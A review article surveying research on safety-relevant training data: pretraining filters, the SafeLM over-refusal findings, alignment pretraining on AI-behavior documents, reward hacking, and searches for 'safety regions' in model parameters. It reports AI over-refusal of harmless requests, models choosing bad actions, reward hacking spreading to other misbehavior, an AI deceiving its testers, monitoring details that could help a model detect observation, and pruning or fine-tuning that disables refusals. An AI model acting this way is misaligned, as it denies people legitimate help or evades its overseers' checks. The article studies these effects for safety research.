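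The evidence on attacks is weaker. With strong steering, an automated attack succeeded on 38.5% of 200 harmful requests for the 4chan model and 46% for the clean one, a difference that could well be due to chance. The 4chan models were also trained on more text in total. Comparing them with a model trained on the same amount of extra text, but from polite forum conversations, would have shown how much of the benefit comes from toxicity itself.

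Li and colleagues explain the result by how models store concepts. A model has many more concepts to represent than it has dimensions in its activations, so concepts have to share directions. They define the entanglement of a concept i as its largest overlap with any other concept j:

entanglement of i = max |vᵢ · vⱼ|, over all j other than i

Each v is a direction of length 1. An entanglement of 0 means no other concept overlaps with this one, and 1 means some other concept lies along the same line. In a toy model with twelve features and four dimensions, a rare feature was more entangled than the common ones, and its entanglement fell as the researchers added data containing it. If toxicity is rare in a model's training data, its direction probably overlaps with those of harmless concepts, so pushing against that direction would disturb those concepts too.

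The direct measurements of entanglement come from the toy model. For the language models, the team trained simple classifiers to detect toxicity from the activations of each attention head, a component that passes information between tokens. With 25% 4chan data, average accuracy rose by only about one percentage point, but more heads yielded very accurate classifiers. This increase matters because the steering method changes only the 30 best heads.

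### Filtering that weakened refusals

A study of refusals found a similar pattern. Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Pretraining*, scored web documents from 0 for safe to 5 for most harmful and trained models of 1.7 billion parameters on different selections. They then taught every model to refuse harmful requests, after which almost none complied. The differences appeared when they fine-tuned the models on grade-school mathematics, which has nothing to do with safety, and tried the harmful requests again:

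| Pretraining data | Harmful requests that succeeded |
|---|---|
| All documents, unchanged | 38.8% |
| Only documents scored 0 | 43.8% |
| The same, plus rewritten versions of documents scored 1 to 3 | 33.6% |
| The same, plus refusals based on documents scored 4 or 5 | 25.1% |
| The same, plus texts explaining why the harmful material is wrong | 20.0% |

Maini and colleagues conclude that a model that has never seen unsafe text doesn't learn how to respond to it. The five-point rise supporting this could partly be noise between training runs, but the fall of almost 24 points from adding protective data is much harder to dismiss as noise.

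The strict filter also removed some material that was not abusive. One example is a web page about a postcard of the 1920 lynchings in Duluth, Minnesota, which the team rewrote so that a parent explains the picture to a child. The original page records a crime without endorsing it, so a model trained only on documents scored 0 may miss some history along with the hateful material.

The finished model, SafeLM, may refuse too much. *Beyond Safe Data* (2026) reports that SafeLM declined to write about a trip to Japan in a Shakespearean style, on the grounds that this would be inappropriate. Maini and colleagues had found no such problem on 300 harmless requests about sensitive topics. But in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026), Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues found that SafeLM refused 33.2% of harmless prompts. When they fine-tuned its base model on their own data instead, the rate fell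 to 17.3%, but attacks succeeded more often. Part of SafeLM's safety therefore seems to come from a general tendency to refuse.

Minder and colleagues kept the harmful documents and added short first-person comments in the voice of the kind of assistant they wanted to create. They added comments to an equal amount of harmless text, so that about a tenth of all documents had one. Their models resisted attacks better than both an unfiltered model and one that was not trained to predict the harmful documents. In smaller experiments, commenting on only the harmful documents or only the harmless ones worked less well. *Beyond Safe Data* also added reflections on safety during pretraining, and the success rate of attacks on the base model fell from 9.89% to 2.92%.

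Toxic text may not be useful at every stage of pretraining. In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) found that models were often most robust when the first 20% to 60% of pretraining contained only safe text and harmful material, rewritten or otherwise treated, was added later. Starting the interventions immediately instead produced models whose activations separated safe from harmful examples more cleanly.

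### Why facts and tendencies may respond differently

O'Brien and colleagues propose a way to reconcile these results with their own. They suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge, such as scientific facts, because only a small part of the training data contains it. If the few papers that report a particular mutation are missing, the model has no other way to learn about it. Toxicity and compliance with harmful requests don't require precise knowledge, only the general ability to write fluent English and follow instructions.

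They tested the idea on two of Maini and colleagues' models, one trained on filtered data and one on unfiltered data. The filtered model was only slightly harder to corrupt than the unfiltered one by fine-tuning on 3,900 harmful examples, and it was clearly easier to corrupt with a prompt that began with examples of an assistant complying with harmful requests. This fits the hypothesis, but they tested only two small models. The grader scored both whether the model tried to comply and whether it succeeded, so the results mix disposition with knowledge.

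Filtering does change what a model tends to do. Before any treatment, Li and colleagues' clean model was less toxic than their 4chan model, and *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* also found that heavier filtering reduced toxic writing. But the change seems easy to reverse. A handful of examples can convey a tendency such as "answer whatever the user asks", while restoring a body of knowledge requires supplying the missing facts. This would explain why a prompt was enough to corrupt the filtered model, while long fine-tuning on biology papers did not fully restore what O'Brien and colleagues had filtered out.

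On this view, the two sets of results are consistent, because filtering made the models more ignorant in both cases. The developer wants a model to know little about bioweapons, but a model that knows little about toxicity lacks a concept that could have been used in later training.

### Refusing questions about a missing subject

If a model has to understand a danger in order to refuse requests about it, then removing dangerous biology should also make refusals worse. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford tested this with medicine as the forbidden subject. They fine-tuned their largest models to refuse common health questions while answering ordinary requests. They then tried new questions of both kinds:

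| Pretraining data | Refusals of health questions | Refusals of ordinary requests |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | Baseline | Baseline |
| Medical tokens removed | Twice the baseline | No notable increase |
| Medical tokens visible, but not trained on | Slightly below the baseline | No notable increase |
| Medical documents removed | Only slightly more often than ordinary requests | Nearly as often as health questions |

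The model trained on the least medical text was the best at refusing to discuss medicine. Rathi and Radford think it learned to separate familiar tokens from unfamiliar ones, which is much easier than judging what a text means. A model trained on data filtered for toxicity can't rely on this distinction, because toxic text mostly consists of words that also appear in the harmless text it was trained on.

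The paper doesn't explain in detail why the document filter did so badly. Most documents contained at least one medical token, so the filter probably left enough medical words in the corpus that they were still familiar to the model, but removed too much for it to understand the subject well.

The shortcut has limits. Rathi and Radford trained simple classifiers on the models' activations to tell text about neurology from text about infectious disease, and the classifiers did poorly on the filtered models. A developer who wanted such a model to answer questions about strokes but refuse questions about viruses would have trouble teaching it the difference. The model might also refuse harmless questions on any subject that was rare in its training data, and a test with everyday requests would not reveal this.

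The experiment therefore supports filtering knowledge, but it complicates the explanation because refusing is a disposition, and it became easier to teach after the filter had removed the relevant knowledge. The most important factor may be whether the unwanted material has its own vocabulary, as medicine and virology do but contempt doesn't.

### What models read about AI

Pretraining data also contains a lot of text about AI, from novels about murderous computers to research on models that deceive their developers. A model that learns from this text how AI systems behave might behave that way when told that it is an AI assistant.

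Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tested this with models of 6.9 billion parameters. For one model, they removed most text about AI, discarding 9.3% of the pretraining data. For two others, they kept all the text and added invented documents, about 1% of the total, in which AI systems behaved badly or well in difficult situations. Each model then chose between a good and a bad action in thousands of scenarios. Some scenarios came from articles and had matching documents in the added data, while others came from textbooks and had none.

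| Pretraining data | Bad choices, article scenarios | Bad choices, textbook scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% |
| Text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Bad behavior added | 51% | 40% |
| Good behavior added | 9% | 6% |

Filtering clearly affected a disposition here, which is further evidence against a strict version of O'Brien and colleagues' hypothesis. Adding good examples had a much larger effect, one that extended to scenarios the team had written no documents about.

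The figures for bad behavior may not show a leaning toward misconduct. Guessing would give 50%, and the unfiltered model was close to that on average. Adding documents about bad behavior moved it only to the level of chance, so the model may have had no firm idea of what an AI assistant would do. The figures for good behavior are far enough from 50% to show a real preference, at least on a test with two options.

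The preference persisted after ordinary fine-tuning. When a prompt also told the models to be helpful, honest and harmless, the unfiltered model made bad choices 34% of the time, and the model trained on good examples did so 9% of the time. The drawback was a drop of two to four points in average scores on general tests. The added documents did not protect the models against emergent misalignment.

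A later study, *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026), suggests that such preferences can be fragile. The team trained a model of about 110 billion parameters on documents about a fictional charter for assigning crews to trading ships. The charter sometimes conflicted with making the most profit. The team then taught the model to assign crews, using 8,192 examples in which the charter and profit favored the same choice. On new cases where the two conflicted, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. When the team replaced 164 of the examples with ones that favored profit, the figure fell to 13%.

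In conversation, this second model still recited the charter and endorsed it about as readily as before. It had kept its knowledge of the rules but lost its disposition to follow them. A safety test consisting only of questions about the model's values would have missed the change.

The 164 conflicting examples came from the same narrow shipping task as the test, so they may have overridden the charter more easily than unrelated training would. Minder and colleagues tried unrelated training by giving their models 60,000 examples about chemistry. In every model, the success rate of direct harmful requests rose from about 2% to between 20% and 60%. Choices in moral dilemmas also got worse, but the models trained on the assistant's comments throughout pretraining still did better than the others. Mixing in 3,000 safety examples prevented most of the damage. A model's tendency to refuse and its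 preferences in moral dilemmas may therefore come from different parts of training, even though both are dispositions.

### How to label a paper about AI deception

A research paper might describe an experiment in which a model deceived its testers and explain how they caught it. Tice and colleagues' filter for text about AI would probably remove this paper, while a judge looking for harmful instructions would probably keep it. The experiments show that the paper's effect on a model depends on what else the model is trained on and when.

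Tice and colleagues trained a model with extra documents about bad behavior in its pretraining data. It made more bad choices than the unfiltered model before fine-tuning, but fewer afterward. They suggest that early exposure to the behavior may have made it easier for later training to target, much as Li and colleagues found for toxicity. When Tice and colleagues added such documents only near the end of pretraining, however, the harm could persist through fine-tuning. The same document might therefore be mildly protective early in training and hazardous later.

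Context within a document also matters. Many of Tice and colleagues' documents about good behavior describe an AI system that considers deceiving someone and decides against it, so a filter for mentions of deception could remove some of the most useful examples. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) describes an Anthropic experiment on reward hacking, which is cheating to get a high score in training. Models that learned to cheat also began to misbehave in other ways, but not if they had first been trained on documents that broke the association between this kind of cheating and bad character. A reader judging those documents for harm might well have flagged them for excusing cheating.

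The deception paper may also pose a different kind of hazard if it explains how developers monitor a model's written reasoning, because the model could use those details to work out when someone is watching. Tice and colleagues give this as a case where filtering may remain important. The details are precise and probably appear in few documents, like the biology knowledge that O'Brien and colleagues were able to filter out.

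Labeling the parts of the paper separately is probably the most sensible approach. A developer could remove the details of the monitoring method and keep the account of the deception, perhaps with a comment on why the deception was wrong. With a single label for the whole paper, the developer would either discard a useful example of misconduct or give the model information about avoiding detection.

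### Abilities that fit neither description

Some targets combine knowledge and disposition in other ways. Extremists, for example, use coded phrases that look harmless to outsiders. The meaning of such a phrase is a precise fact, and a filter could plausibly keep a model from learning it. But the model would then fail to recognize the phrase when a moderator asked about it, and might repeat the phrase without any hostile tendency.

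Persuasion is harder to classify. It isn't a disposition, because a model can be very good at persuading people and still decline to mislead them. It also isn't a set of precise facts. A model can learn it from speeches, advertisements, novels, court judgments and letters to the editor, few of which a classifier would flag as hazardous. Rathi and Radford mention a related problem when they say that developers want models to help write good prose but not to help run disinformation campaigns.

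Filtering training data can do little to prevent a model from writing propaganda. Removing propaganda manuals might cost the model a few specialized techniques, but it would still know how to persuade, and removing all persuasive text would ruin its writing. The shortcut that worked for medicine wouldn't help either, because a misleading leaflet about vaccines uses much the same words as an honest one. A developer who wants the model to write only the honest leaflet will probably have to train it to consider whether a claim is true and what the user wants the leaflet for.

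## Safety datasets and the search for safety parameters

If a model's refusals depended on a small group of parameters, a developer could protect the refusals during later fine-tuning by freezing that group and training only the rest. Researchers have therefore searched trained models for such a group, which they often call a safety region. In gradient routing, by contrast, developers decide before training which parameters will encode a subject.

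Searches for safety parameters usually label data by source. A team calls one dataset "safety" and another "utility", scores the model's parameters on each, and keeps those that score high on the safety data but not on the utility data. Any consistent difference between the two datasets therefore counts as safety.

### Subtracting one dataset from another

Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*, introduced a design that later studies have reused. Their safety dataset is protective data, consisting of refusals that Llama-2-7B-Chat gave to harmful instructions from the AdvBench collection. For their utility dataset, they took Alpaca-Cleaned, a collection of everyday instructions and answers, and used a list of phrases to filter out anything related to safety. They sampled 128 examples from each dataset.

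The team then gave every parameter one score per dataset, which estimates how much the model's predictions on that dataset would change if the parameter were zero. The safety region is a set difference:

safety region = (top q% of parameters on safety data) − (top p% of parameters on utility data)

Suppose parameters 1 to 4 score highest on the safety data and parameters 3 to 6 score highest on the utility data. Subtracting the second set from the first leaves parameters 1 and 2 as the safety region. Parameters 3 and 4 matter just as much for refusals, but they are excluded because they also matter for other tasks. The safety region therefore contains only parameters that matter for refusals and matter little for other tasks, and these may be a small part of what a refusal requires.

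Wei and colleagues found that disabling less than 3% of the parameters made the model comply with nearly all harmful instructions, while its average accuracy on six tests of reasoning and reading stayed above 50%, compared with 58% originally. When they skipped the subtraction and disabled the top safety parameters, accuracy fell to about 35%.

They describe the loss of utility as mild, but random guessing would average about 37.5% on these tests, since three offer two options and three offer four. A model at 50% has therefore lost almost 40% of its accuracy above chance. A variant that works with directions instead of individual parameters did better. In one setting, it kept accuracy at 58% while the model complied with 71% of harmful instructions under normal use.

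What the region does is harder to determine, because the safety data differs from Alpaca in several ways. It is mostly about crime, it contains refusals instead of answers, and Llama wrote the refusals itself but not the Alpaca answers. Any of these differences could make a parameter score high on the safety data alone.

The team repeated the search with only the opening of each refusal, such as "I am sorry", and it worked about as well as with the full responses. The region may therefore have more to do with starting a refusal than with judging whether a request is harmful.

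The team also trained a simple classifier on the activations of each of the model's 1,024 attention heads to tell harmful instructions from harmless ones. More than half of these classifiers were over 95% accurate, but disabling the heads with the most accurate classifiers affected refusals less than disabling the safety region did, for the same loss of utility. Information about the difference between the datasets is widespread in the model, so finding it in one place is weak evidence that refusals depend on that place.

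Freezing the region also gave little protection against fine-tuning. Wei and colleagues froze the top-scoring safety parameters and fine-tuned the model on 100 ordinary Alpaca examples. With 67% of all parameters frozen, the model complied with 89% of harmful instructions, compared with 94% when nothing was frozen. The researchers suspect that fine-tuning creates new routes around the original mechanism.

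### Ten datasets, one model

If a safety region is a property of the model, researchers should find the same one whichever harmful questions they use. Li, Su and colleagues tested this for four methods in *Can LLM Safety Be Ensured by Constraining Parameter Regions?* (2026). Wei and colleagues' method selects individual parameters using one of two scores, SNIP or Wanda. SafeNeuron selects whole rows or columns of parameters, SafeLayer selects a block of neighboring layers, and NLSR selects entries in the small matrices that LoRA adds to a model.

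For each method, the team took the dataset from the original paper and drew nine more of the same size from PKU-SafeRLHF. For SafeNeuron and the method of Wei and colleagues, they drew only questions at the highest severity level, so these samples depend on that dataset's severity labels.

They compared the ten resulting regions by intersection over union:

overlap = parameters in all ten regions / parameters in at least one region

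An overlap of 1 means that all ten regions are identical, and 0 means that no parameter is in all of them. The table gives the range across models and settings, before and after the team subtracted the parameters that matter for Alpaca-Cleaned.

| Method | Overlap of ten regions | After subtracting utility parameters |
|---|---|---|
| SNIP | 0.28–0.46 | 0.15–0.26 |
| Wanda | 0.55–0.72 | 0.25–0.37 |
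| SafeNeuron | 0.48–0.62 | 0.14–0.19 |
| NLSR, Llama 3 and Qwen | 0.39–0.45 | 0.08–0.09 |
| NLSR, Mistral | 0.01 | 0.001 |

SafeLayer is missing because the team could not get its second stage to work. The first stage looks for the layers where a model begins to represent harmful and harmless questions differently, and it found much the same layers with all ten datasets. The second stage is supposed to find exactly where that block of layers ends. For Llama 2, it placed the end at several different layers with one dataset, and at other layers with other datasets.

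Li and colleagues conclude that current methods do not find a stable region independent of the dataset, and that such a region may not exist. Their measurements are useful, but the low figures are weaker evidence for these conclusions than they appear.

### What a ten-way overlap can hide

Suppose the ten regions are the same size, 80% of each is common to all ten, and the remaining 20% appears in no other region. If each region has size 1, the intersection is 0.8, and the union is 0.8 plus ten separate pieces of 0.2, or 2.8.

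overlap = 0.8 / 2.8 = 0.29

That is almost the lowest SNIP figure in the table, even though all the regions share four-fifths of their parameters. With only two such regions, the overlap would be 0.8/1.2, or 0.67. The ten-way figure is lower because each additional region adds its own unshared parameters to the union, while the intersection cannot grow.

This is the most favorable reading of 0.29. At the other extreme, each parameter outside the shared core could be missing from just one of the ten regions, and the core would then be only about 31% of each region. The ten-way figure is consistent with both cases, but a developer would want to know which one applies. In the first case, there is a large core to protect. In the second, most of each region consists of parameters shared by nine of the ten regions, and a rule such as "in at least eight of ten regions" would recover many more of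 them than a strict intersection.

Reporting the overlap for each pair of datasets would help, especially alongside a count of how many regions contain each parameter. Li and colleagues plot the pairwise overlaps for SafeNeuron on Llama 3. The dataset from the method's original paper overlapped with each of the nine PKU-SafeRLHF samples by at least 0.10 less than any two of those samples overlapped with each other. Adding this dataset last reduced the overall overlap by 23.7%, while adding the last PKU-SafeRLHF sample reduced it by 3.3%.

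Changing the source of the questions therefore had a much larger effect than drawing another sample from the same source. But the nine samples from the same source also disagreed with each other. The final overlap in that experiment was 0.19, so these nine must have had an overlap of about 0.25 before the sample from a different source was added. Each sample contained only 200 questions, so some of this disagreement is probably sampling noise. Repeating the test with samples of several sizes would show how much.

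The team compares its figures with a perfect score of 1 but gives no chance baseline. If ten searches each picked 1% of the parameters at random, the expected overlap would be less than one in a quintillion. Even the NLSR figure of 0.01, where each search picks 20%, is tens of thousands of times higher than chance, so all of these methods find some parameters that recur across searches.

However, random choice is too weak a baseline. The Wanda score multiplies a parameter's size by the typical size of its input, so large parameters tend to score high on any text. Ten datasets of cooking questions might also produce regions that overlap substantially. Without a comparison to non-safety datasets like these, it is unclear how much of the overlap is related to safety.

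The subtraction gives a partial answer. For SafeNeuron on Llama-2-7B, overlap fell from 0.62 to 0.16 once the team removed the utility region. Suppose the ten original regions together contain 100 neurons, of which 62 are in all ten. If x of those 62 are also utility neurons, and subtraction removes nothing else, then

(62 − x) / (100 − x) = 0.16, so x ≈ 55

If subtraction also removes neurons outside the shared core, x must be even larger. So of the 62 neurons identified with all ten safety datasets, which are the most stable part of this safety region, at least 55 (almost 90%) were also important for everyday instructions and therefore not specific to safety.

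This is a stronger argument against a separate safety region than the low overlap itself, although it depends on the utility data. Alpaca-Cleaned includes many kinds of instructions, and a model needs some of the same abilities to understand a request for a poem as it does to understand a request for bomb-making instructions. Using a narrower utility dataset, such as arithmetic, would probably have removed fewer neurons and left a more stable region, but that region would have included more general language ability.

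Li and colleagues also built datasets that each cover a single kind of harm, such as drugs, human trafficking or cybercrime. With SNIP and Wanda, the more similar the questions in two datasets were, the more their regions overlapped, with correlations between 0.51 and 0.77. Each correlation is based on only ten pairs, from five categories, so the lower ones could be due to chance. For SafeNeuron, which they tested on twelve categories, the correlations were only 0.12 to 0.28. At least for Wanda, then, the regions appear to partly reflect the subject of the questions.

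### Safety training and mathematics

Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct*, looked for safety in the changes that training makes to a model's parameters. They subtracted the parameters of a base model from those of its publicly released, safety-trained version. They then used singular value decomposition, a standard technique, to break each of the resulting matrices into directions ranked by how much of the change they account for.

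They then fine-tuned the safety-trained model further and split each new change in two:

- part along the safety directions = U Uᵀ Δ
- part outside them = Δ − U Uᵀ Δ

Δ is the new change to a matrix, and the columns of U are the top-ranked directions from the earlier safety training. Suppose a model has two parameters, safety training moved only the first, and later fine-tuning changes them by 3 and 4. This change splits into (3, 0) along the safety direction and (0, 4) outside it. Measured by squared size, 9/25 of the change, or 36%, lies along the safety direction.

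If those directions were special to safety, harmful fine-tuning should affect them more than useful fine-tuning does. Ponkshe and colleagues tested this with 20,000 mathematics word problems as the useful data and 4,000 unsafe answers from BeaverTails as the harmful data. The share of the change along the safety directions was about the same for both datasets. It was also about the same along two control sets of directions, one picked at random from the safety training's own list and the other taken from a random matrix.

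The directions did differ in how much they affected behavior. The team kept only the part of each change that lay along some of the directions, then tested the resulting model on school mathematics and on harmful requests. The table, calculated from the paper's scores, shows how much of the full effect of fine-tuning remained when they kept a quarter of the directions. The random directions are those from the first control.

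| Model | Mathematics, top directions | Mathematics, random directions | Harmfulness, top directions | Harmfulness, random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 35% | 13% | 39% | 24% |
| Llama 2 7B | 40% | 30% | 36% | 10% |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 43% | 21% | 46% | 20% |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 27% | 18% | 35% | 12% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0% | 14% | 32% | 17% |

The top directions from safety training made harmful fine-tuning more effective in every model, and they made mathematics training more effective in four of the five. The paper concludes that these directions amplify useful and harmful learning equally and reflect general learning. The evidence that the amplification is equal is weaker. In Llama 2 7B, choosing the top directions more than tripled the share of the harmfulness gain that survived, but raised the surviving share of the mathematics gain by only a third. This difference may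 be noise, because fine-tuning improved mathematics by ten percentage points or less in that model and in Qwen 2.5 7B, so a single point on the test changes the mathematics shares by 10% or more.

The team also tried the reverse. They fine-tuned on a mixture of mathematics and harmful answers, then removed the part of the update along the safety directions. Harmfulness and mathematical ability fell together, so this method could not filter out only the harm.

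Source labels are a problem here too, because the first "safety" change is the difference between a base model and its released version, which includes all the training the company did in between. In Qwen 2.5 1.5B, that training raised the mathematics score from 21% to 47%. The directions that produced this gain would very likely help with more mathematics.

Ponkshe and colleagues tried to isolate safety by fine-tuning two of the base models on the safe answers in BeaverTails, and found the same pattern. But this lowered the harmfulness of Llama 2 7B only from 4.27 to 3.54 on a scale from 1 to 5, while Meta's own version scores 1.74. Training on answers that annotators had labeled safe evidently did not make the model very safe, so the resulting directions may contain little of what makes Meta's version refuse.

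The useful data consisted of mathematics word problems, which have almost nothing in common with questions about crime. This should have made the two kinds of learning easy to separate, so the failure to separate them is more convincing than it would have been with ordinary conversation. However, the two datasets differ in subject, format and length as well as harm, so comparing them is a poor way to detect a small component specific to safety. Helpful answers to sensitive but acceptable questions, such as how a locksmith opens a jammed door, would be better useful data for that purpose. The two fine-tuning runs would then differ mainly in harm, and researchers could check whether the safety directions contain more of that difference than random directions do.

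A second useful dataset would also help interpret the paper's most surprising result. The main directions of the harmful training run overlapped more with those of the mathematics run than with those of the company's alignment training. The team argues that a shared safety component should have produced the opposite. But the harmful and mathematics runs were both short, started from the same model and used the same settings, while the company's training was far longer. Two harmless runs, say on mathematics and cooking, might overlap just as much. If so, the result mostly reflects similarities between short fine-tuning runs.

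### Evidence for a separate component

Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026) provide the best evidence on the other side in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*. They reused the set difference, but looked instead for parameters that help a model produce a harmful answer once its refusals have failed. Their harmful data consists of harmful answers to AdvBench requests, and their utility data is again a filtered version of Alpaca.

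They needed to disable only about 0.0005% to 0.001% of the parameters, far fewer than in the 2024 study. Across three models from the Llama and Qwen families, harmful answers became much rarer under most attacks. For example, under an attack that translates requests into other languages, average harmfulness scores fell from 0.15–0.34 to about 0.001–0.002 on a scale from 0 to 1. Other results were much weaker. Against prompts containing hundreds of examples of compliance, Llama's score fell only from 0.43 to 0.24. After fine-tuning on harmless data, the largest Qwen model scored 0.15 with the parameters disabled and 0.22 with them intact.

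Several controls support this finding. Disabling the same number of random parameters of similar size had essentially no effect, and disabling the next-ranked parameters worked less well. When the team used the same method to try to remove the ability to answer trivia questions, harmful answers deteriorated in step with the trivia answers, so the method does not make every ability look separable.

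They also tested whether different kinds of harm depend on the same parameters. They sorted AdvBench by category and excluded requests that belonged to both categories being compared, such as malware that steals personal data. Parameters they had found using only malware requests also reduced hate speech and instructions for physical harm. In pairwise comparisons, the parameter sets for harm categories overlapped substantially with each other but had almost no overlap with the set for trivia.

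Alignment training seems to create much of this separation. In published checkpoints of OLMo 3 7B, disabling the parameters reduced harmfulness by 38.5% after supervised fine-tuning and by 94.1% after DPO. Both reductions were measured at the same allowed loss of trivia accuracy, with the model unable to refuse. Models without alignment training generally showed a much worse trade-off between harmfulness and utility.

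The component that the search found seems to be defined partly by subject, and not by harm alone. After the intervention, Llama refused 70.1% of harmless questions about personal finance, up from 2.3%. The Qwen models still answered nearly all of them but often apologized first. Orgad and colleagues think that parameters for harmful answers are tied to whatever subjects a model has learned to refuse, and models learn to refuse some financial questions, such as those about insider trading.

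*Why Do Large Language Models Generate Harmful Content?* (Ganguli and Moraffah, 2026) offers some support for a localized component. It traces harmful output to the later layers, where a sparse set of neurons acts as a gate. Orgad and colleagues also found that few components matter, but they disagree about the location, having found harmful generation spread more broadly across layers than refusal.

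*NeST* (2026), a paper on a safety-tuning method, seems to contradict Li and colleagues. Its safety neurons, identified separately from two harmful datasets, overlapped by 90.2% on average. Part of the difference comes from the number of regions compared. Two equal regions with that overlap share about 95% of their neurons. If ten regions all shared the same 95% and nothing else, their ten-way overlap would be about 0.65, which is within the range for Wanda before subtraction. *NeST* also used the same harmless prompts to identify both sets of neurons, so only the harmful half of the contrast changed.

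### Whether the region, the method or the label is at fault

Low overlap could mean that models have no safety region, that the methods are too crude to find one, or that datasets called "safety" label different things. A better algorithm would not help if the region did not exist, and it would help only a little if the datasets covered different behaviors.

The methods are clearly part of the problem. On the same models and questions, SNIP regions overlapped by as little as 0.28 and Wanda regions by at least 0.55, though both scores are supposed to measure a parameter's importance. NLSR has a further difficulty because LoRA represents a change as the product of two small matrices, and many different pairs have the same product. Two training runs could therefore change a model in the same way but produce matrices with their largest entries in different places, which may be why the overlap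 for Mistral was so low.

Even accurate measurements of overlap can be misleading when the regions differ in size. Orgad and colleagues compared two methods of finding refusal parameters in Llama. The methods had similar effects on behavior, but one selected about 2,600 times as many parameters as the other, and the overlap was only 0.02%. If that figure is an intersection over union, the highest possible value was about 0.04%, so roughly half of the smaller set was inside the larger one. If it is a share of the smaller set, the two sets barely overlap, and removing quite different parameters can make a model's refusals fail in similar ways.

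A model may have several sets of parameters that can each disrupt the same behavior. Searches would then return different sets without any of them being wrong, and overlap would be the wrong test of whether a safety region exists. Li and colleagues acknowledge that they measured only whether regions coincide and did not dispute that the methods can be effective. A better test is to disable the region found with one dataset and see how the model behaves on another. The study of harmful answers did this, and disabling parameters found with AdvBench also reduced harmful answers to requests from two other collections. It did not check whether searches based on those collections would have selected the same parameters.

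The labels themselves differ in a way that is easy to miss. An example combines a request with a response, and either can change:

| | Model refuses | Model answers |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful request | "Safety" data in the 2024 study | "Harmful" data in the 2026 study |
| Harmless request | Used by neither study | "Utility" data in both studies |

The 2024 study compared opposite corners of this table, so both the request and the response differed. The region it found could be related to harmful subjects, to refusing, or to both. In the 2026 study, the model answers in both datasets and only the request varies. This comparison is cleaner, but it can't separate harm from the subjects that harmful requests tend to be about, which would explain the trouble with personal finance.

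The missing data, refusals of harmless requests, would be easy to collect. A text-only model can properly decline to book a flight or give tomorrow's lottery numbers, and some models wrongly refuse to explain how to kill a Python process, which only means stopping a program. Comparing these refusals with refusals of harmful requests would keep the response constant. If the resulting parameter regions agreed across data sources, and disabling one changed only how the model handled harmful requests, that would be good evidence that some parameters respond specifically to harm. If larger and better-matched datasets still produced neither stable regions nor effects that carried over, the view that no such region exists would become much more plausible.

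Existing evidence counts against a single region for safety in general. Orgad and colleagues searched separately for parameters involved in producing harmful answers, refusing, recognizing harmful requests and explaining why they are harmful. No two of these sets had an intersection over union above 0.033. Disabling the parameters for producing harmful answers left the other three abilities largely intact, although the team sometimes had to supply the opening words of an answer to stop the model from refusing. They could disable recognition separately in Qwen, but in Llama they found no way to disable it without damaging the model's general knowledge and its ability to write coherently. Datasets of refusals and of harmful answers can therefore both be called "safety" data and still lead to different parameters, and whether those parameters can be separated at all depends partly on the model.

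## Can the line between safety data and capability data be drawn at all?

Every search for safety parameters began with a set of "safety" examples and a set of "utility" examples, and filtering and unlearning begin with a similar split. If the split were clean, researchers could label a document once and reuse the label in any study. That would require four claims to be true:

1. Safety and capability exclude each other, so an example that improves one has no bearing on the other.
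2. Each example has its own relevance to safety, whatever else is in the training data.
3. That relevance does not depend on who uses the model.
4. There is a non-arbitrary threshold between relevant examples and the rest.

None of these claims is true as stated, but some of them fail in ways that matter little in practice.

### Do safety and capability exclude each other?

A model usually has to understand a request to refuse it well. Someone who asks which cleaning products they should never mix probably wants to avoid an accident. A model that can't tell this question from an attempt to poison someone will refuse harmless requests or help with harmful ones. Rathi and Radford's models could refuse medical questions without understanding medicine, but only because the whole subject was off limits.

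In *Safetywashing* (2024), Ren, Basart and colleagues measured how closely safety benchmark scores follow general capability. They collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 tests of knowledge and reasoning. They then used principal component analysis, which summarizes many measurements with a few, to give each model a single capability score. This score accounted for about 71% of the variation in the test results. They compared the models' ranking by capability with their ranking on each safety benchmark, where a higher score always means a safer model. A correlation of 1 means the two rankings match exactly, and −1 means one is the reverse of the other.

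| Benchmark | What counts as safe | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognizing everyday moral considerations | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 0.79 |
| Human-written jailbreaks | Resisting attacks | −0.31 |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding ruthless behavior in text games | −0.50 |
| Sycophancy | Not echoing the user's opinion | −0.67 |
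| WMDP biology | Lacking hazardous knowledge | −0.88 |

For comparison, the capability tests correlated with each other at about 0.68 on average, so ETHICS measures capability as well as most of them do. Ren and colleagues conclude that around half of the safety benchmarks mostly track capability or computing power. They call presenting capability gains as safety progress "safetywashing". They suggest that tests of moral knowledge follow capability while tests of a model's tendencies may not, but they warn against relying on that distinction without measuring.

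The correlation is reversed for WMDP, because more capable models nearly always know more hazardous biology, which counts as less safe. Even so, the filters of O'Brien and colleagues lowered WMDP scores by several points and barely changed MMLU scores. When two scores rise together as developers build better models, that doesn't show that the same documents are responsible for both.

Safety benchmarks often give conflicting results too, so "safety" is not a single quantity that could be the opposite of capability. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and found that benchmarks meant to measure the same safety concept often ranked the models quite differently. *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026) found that many of the benchmarks that pass the test in *Safetywashing* barely correlate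 with each other, although three jailbreak tests do correlate.

Even one dataset can fall on both sides of the line. BBQ asks questions designed to reveal social stereotypes. Some are ambiguous, meaning that the context does not contain the answer and a model should say so, while the rest can be answered from the context. Ren and colleagues report that scores on the ambiguous questions correlate with capability at −0.37 and scores on the rest at 0.77. Desai and colleagues found that overall accuracy on BBQ tracks reasoning benchmarks more closely than it tracks other bias benchmarks. This accuracy is often the only measure of bias that companies report for new commercial models.

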